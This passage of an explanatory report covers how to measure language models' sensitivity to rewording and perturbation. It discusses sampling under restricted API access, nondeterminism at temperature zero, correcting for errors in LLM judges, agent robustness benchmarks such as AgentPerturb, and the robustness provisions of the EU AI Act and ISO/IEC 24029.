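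Predicting a model's results from those of other models is riskier. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicts a new model's benchmark scores from five known scores and the results of older models, with a median error of 4.83 points. That may be accurate enough for a rough comparison, but four of the eight models in *Brittlebench* had an average drop smaller than this error, even counting only the most harmful change in each group. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) used results from weaker models to predict those of the strongest. All but one of the prediction methods did worse than averaging the new model's marks on a random sample of questions.

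It is still not safe to report the accuracy of the best template found. If 100 templates all had a true accuracy of 70% and each were tested on a different 100 questions, the top score would be about 81% by luck. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that PromptEval covers a fixed set of prompts, and proposes a separate correction for selecting the best one.

### Why ensembles of large models are rarely trained for the purpose

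Training another large model costs far more than testing one. Meta reports that training Llama 3.1 70B took 7.0 million GPU-hours, while *Brittlebench* used an estimated 300 GPU-hours to test all six of its open-weight models. At $2 per GPU-hour, training five copies of Llama 3.1 70B from different random seeds would cost about $70 million.

An ensemble made by training the same model several times would show whether another training run would have given the same answer. Adapters and repeated samples can't show this, because they depend on a single training run. Models from other companies differ in so many ways that an evaluator can't attribute their disagreement to chance in training.

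Hamidieh and colleagues say that when other companies' models are used as a substitute, each should count in proportion to its credibility. They could weight their models equally because all were similar in size and ability. On the hardest questions, no other model may be as capable as the strongest one, so disagreement may only show that the others don't know the answer.

### What limited access does to a score

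Companies usually offer their best models only through their own servers, and four features of this arrangement can distort a sensitivity score.

If the company hides token probabilities, the evaluator has to sample answers and count them instead. An answer with a 5% probability is missing from 60% of sets of ten samples, so a count often makes the model look steadier than it is. The evaluator also can't calculate the sensitivity index POSIX, which requires token probabilities.

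When a model's reasoning is hidden, an evaluator can compare only its answers. Two wordings of a question may lead to the same number by different reasoning, some of it faulty, and the evaluator won't see the fault. If the answers differ, the evaluator can't tell whether the model misread the question or made a mistake in the last step.

A company may also update a model without announcing it. If an evaluator asks the original questions before an update and the variants after it, changes caused by the update look like sensitivity to wording. Evaluators can reduce this problem by using a dated version of the model, as *Brittlebench* did for GPT-5, and by mixing originals and variants in random order. Repeating a few originals throughout the test helps detect a change.

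Identical requests can also produce different replies at temperature zero. Computers round the results of additions, so (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 can differ slightly from 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). Servers process requests from many users in batches, and the size of a batch can affect the order of the additions inside the model. If two tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which one is chosen, and that choice affects the rest of the reply. In 2025, Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, sent the same request 1,000 times at temperature zero to a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. They got 80 different replies, which all began with the same 102 tokens.

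Even at temperature zero, a large model can give different answers to identical requests. This inflates scores for sensitivity to wording, because some answers would have changed without any rewording. An evaluator can measure the effect by sending the original questions twice. If 2% of the answers change between identical requests and 5% change after rewording, the wording probably accounts for only about three of the five percentage points.

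### Comparing long answers

Suppose a town asks a model whether to build a flood wall. One reply recommends the wall because the risk of flooding has tripled, and another because insurance would become cheaper. The recommendation is the same, but the different reasons matter if the risk has not in fact tripled.

An evaluator can compare the conclusions, the supporting claims or both. If one reply makes ten claims and the other makes eight, with six in common, the overlap is six of 12 distinct claims, or 50%. The other six may be harmless, since two good essays can mention different facts. The evaluator should count contradictions separately, because contradictory replies can't both be right.

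People can't read every pair of answers. With 20 variants of each question and ten sampled answers to each variant, each model produces 200 answers per question, which form 19,900 pairs. Across 500 questions and five models, that is almost 50 million pairs. Comparing every answer with a single reference answer reduces this to about 500,000 comparisons, but evaluators would normally still use a language model to make them.

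The judge is sensitive to wording too. Maia Polo and colleagues had GPT-4o mini judge four models' replies to 805 requests, using 100 differently worded sets of instructions. The ranking of the models changed in 36% of cases, even though their replies stayed the same. The models had similar abilities, so small shifts could reorder them, but evaluators often use judges for such close comparisons.

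Occasional false alarms can also make stable answers look unstable. If a judge wrongly reports a difference in 5% of comparisons, and an evaluator compares 20 variants with the original, there is a 64% chance of at least one false alarm when nothing has changed. An evaluator can correct the average rate if people label a sample of pairs. Let *f* be the share of matching pairs that the judge calls different, and *m* the share of different pairs that it calls the same. Then

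true rate of difference = (reported rate − *f*)/(1 − *f* − *m*)

If the judge reports differences in 10% of pairs, with *f* = 6% and *m* = 10%, the true rate is only about 4.8%. Error rates of this size are realistic, since human annotators disagreed with Faghih and colleagues' automatic checks on 7.6% of pairs of school maths questions, which are much shorter than essays. The correction fails if the judge makes more mistakes with one model's style than with another's, so the labelled sample should include answers from every model in the test.

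### Agents that act over many steps

An agent is a model that works through a task in steps, for example by searching files, running programs or controlling a vehicle. Each action affects the input the agent receives next. If a rewording has a 2% chance of changing the action at each step, the original and reworded runs have a 64% chance of diverging within 50 steps. After that, the two agents receive different inputs, so differences between their later actions no longer reflect the wording alone.

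One solution is to hold the situation fixed and test a single decision. Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues (2026) do this in *Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations*, mainly with models that drive a simulated car on a motorway. The prompt describes nearby vehicles, and the model chooses to change lanes left or right, accelerate, slow down or do nothing.

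The researchers could change the prompt by telling the model to drive cautiously or aggressively, removing worked examples and shuffling the details. They could also change the observations by adding noise to the sensor readings or removing up to three of the four types of reading (position, speed, acceleration and lane). There are 15 ways to keep at least one type of reading, so these options give 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 15 = 240 settings. Taking five samples for each setting at each of 20 frozen moments requires 24,000 replies, which the researchers estimate could cost more than $100.

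Many of these changes alter the meaning of the input. A driver told to be aggressive, or one who can't see where the other cars are, may have good reason to act differently. The main score avoids part of this problem by measuring the share of settings in which five replies to the same setting contained at least three different actions. That share was 60% for Llama 3.2 3B, 52% for Dolphin 3.0 8B and 24% for Qwen3 8B. These figures show how much the models' replies varied within each setting, at a temperature of 0.7, rather than how much a change of setting altered their decisions.

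To save money, Chakraborty and colleagues also used a search that favours changes likely to make the replies more varied. Searches limited to about 60 settings found unsettled replies in 43–47% of those settings, and the researchers conclude that partial searches are efficient. But the share across nearly all 240 settings was 45–46%, so 60 random settings should have done about as well on this measure.

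Chakraborty and colleagues also let Qwen drive through ten complete runs with prompts chosen from the frozen tests. Some of these prompts led to crashes, but the researchers found it hard to cause crashes consistently, partly because the new situations differed from the 20 they had studied. A frozen test can therefore find doubtful decisions with little effort, but it can't replace complete runs.

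In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) tested complete runs with newer models. They used 25 tasks from APEX-Agents, which covers work in banking, consulting and law, and 25 from Toolathlon, where agents use ordinary software. For each task, they altered the user's message, the written procedures, the information carried over or the descriptions of the tools. Each alteration removed something, added something irrelevant or introduced an error. The table gives average scores out of 100 for some of the ten models.

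| Model | APEX-Agents, original | APEX-Agents, altered | Toolathlon, original | Toolathlon, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.5 | 80.6 | 34.0 | 29.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 | 68.2 | 32.0 | 28.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 84.0 | 80.3 | 32.0 | 24.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.0 | 47.0 | 28.0 | 21.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 32.0 | 23.0 |
| Average of all ten | 70.3 | 55.0 | 25.0 | 18.4 |

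All ten models did worse on both benchmarks, which is hard to explain by chance. DeepSeek V4 Flash had the highest original score on APEX-Agents and lost almost half of it, so doing well on clean tasks did not guarantee robustness.

The figures for individual models are less certain because each agent attempted each version of a task only once. Toolathlon runs either pass or fail, so one success among the 25 original tasks is worth four points, more than Claude Opus 5 lost. GPT-5.6 Sol's original score of 34.0 isn't possible with 25 pass-or-fail runs, so Xu and colleagues must have counted some of its runs differently. They also left out 54 of Toolathlon's 79 tasks because the full set of runs did not finish within their computing budget. If those tasks tended to be longer, the test omitted the ones where an early difference has the most time to grow.

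The scores also combine the ability to ignore irrelevant text, which should make no difference to the answer, with the harder task of noticing a false number and finding the right value. On APEX-Agents, irrelevant additions did the most damage in the five models with detailed results. On Toolathlon, the largest losses came from removing information from the user's message, which the agent was supposed to ask for.

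Xu and colleagues read 30 runs in which DeepSeek V4 Flash failed after succeeding on the original task. In 27 of them, the agent never remarked that anything might be wrong, and in 13 its first mistake was to accept a corrupted value and carry it into later work. These runs show how errors can spread, but not how rarely agents notice them, because the sample excludes runs in which the agent noticed a problem and recovered.

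Breaking results down by type of change can also prevent a misleading conclusion. *Alpha* (2026) compared a language model with a scripted planner on robot tasks and found that the model succeeded in 44% of runs and the script in 64%. In 60 pairs of runs, which included sensor and movement faults, the two had identical results. The entire gap came from the other 15 pairs, in which the researchers corrupted the planner's output. *Alpha* concludes that the language model reasons as well as the script under physical faults, but the faults may have determined the outcome of those runs whatever the planner did.

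More disruption does not always do more harm. In *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026), GPT-5.2 did almost perfectly when the test moved it to a new position every ten steps, but less frequent moves could lower its accuracy. Testing only one frequency could therefore have made the moves look either helpful or harmful. Passing a test with random changes also does not rule out failures that a search would find. *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners* (2026) searches for new names for the objects in planning problems, and some of these names make even strong models fail, although names make no difference to conventional planning software.

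### What the law and the standards require

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those caused by interaction with people or other systems. It also requires measures against deliberate attacks where appropriate. Under Article 13, the instructions for use must state the level of robustness the provider has tested the system for. But the Act doesn't specify which perturbations to use, how many samples to take or what score is good enough, so two providers can report robustness levels that aren't comparable.

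These duties were to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws.

The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 (2021) surveys statistical, formal and empirical methods. Part 2 (2023) covers formal methods, which try to prove that a network's output stays within limits for every input in a defined region. These methods suit a sensor reading that may be off by up to 2%, but nobody has an equally exact definition of all the ways to ask the same question, or of all the situations an agent might encounter.
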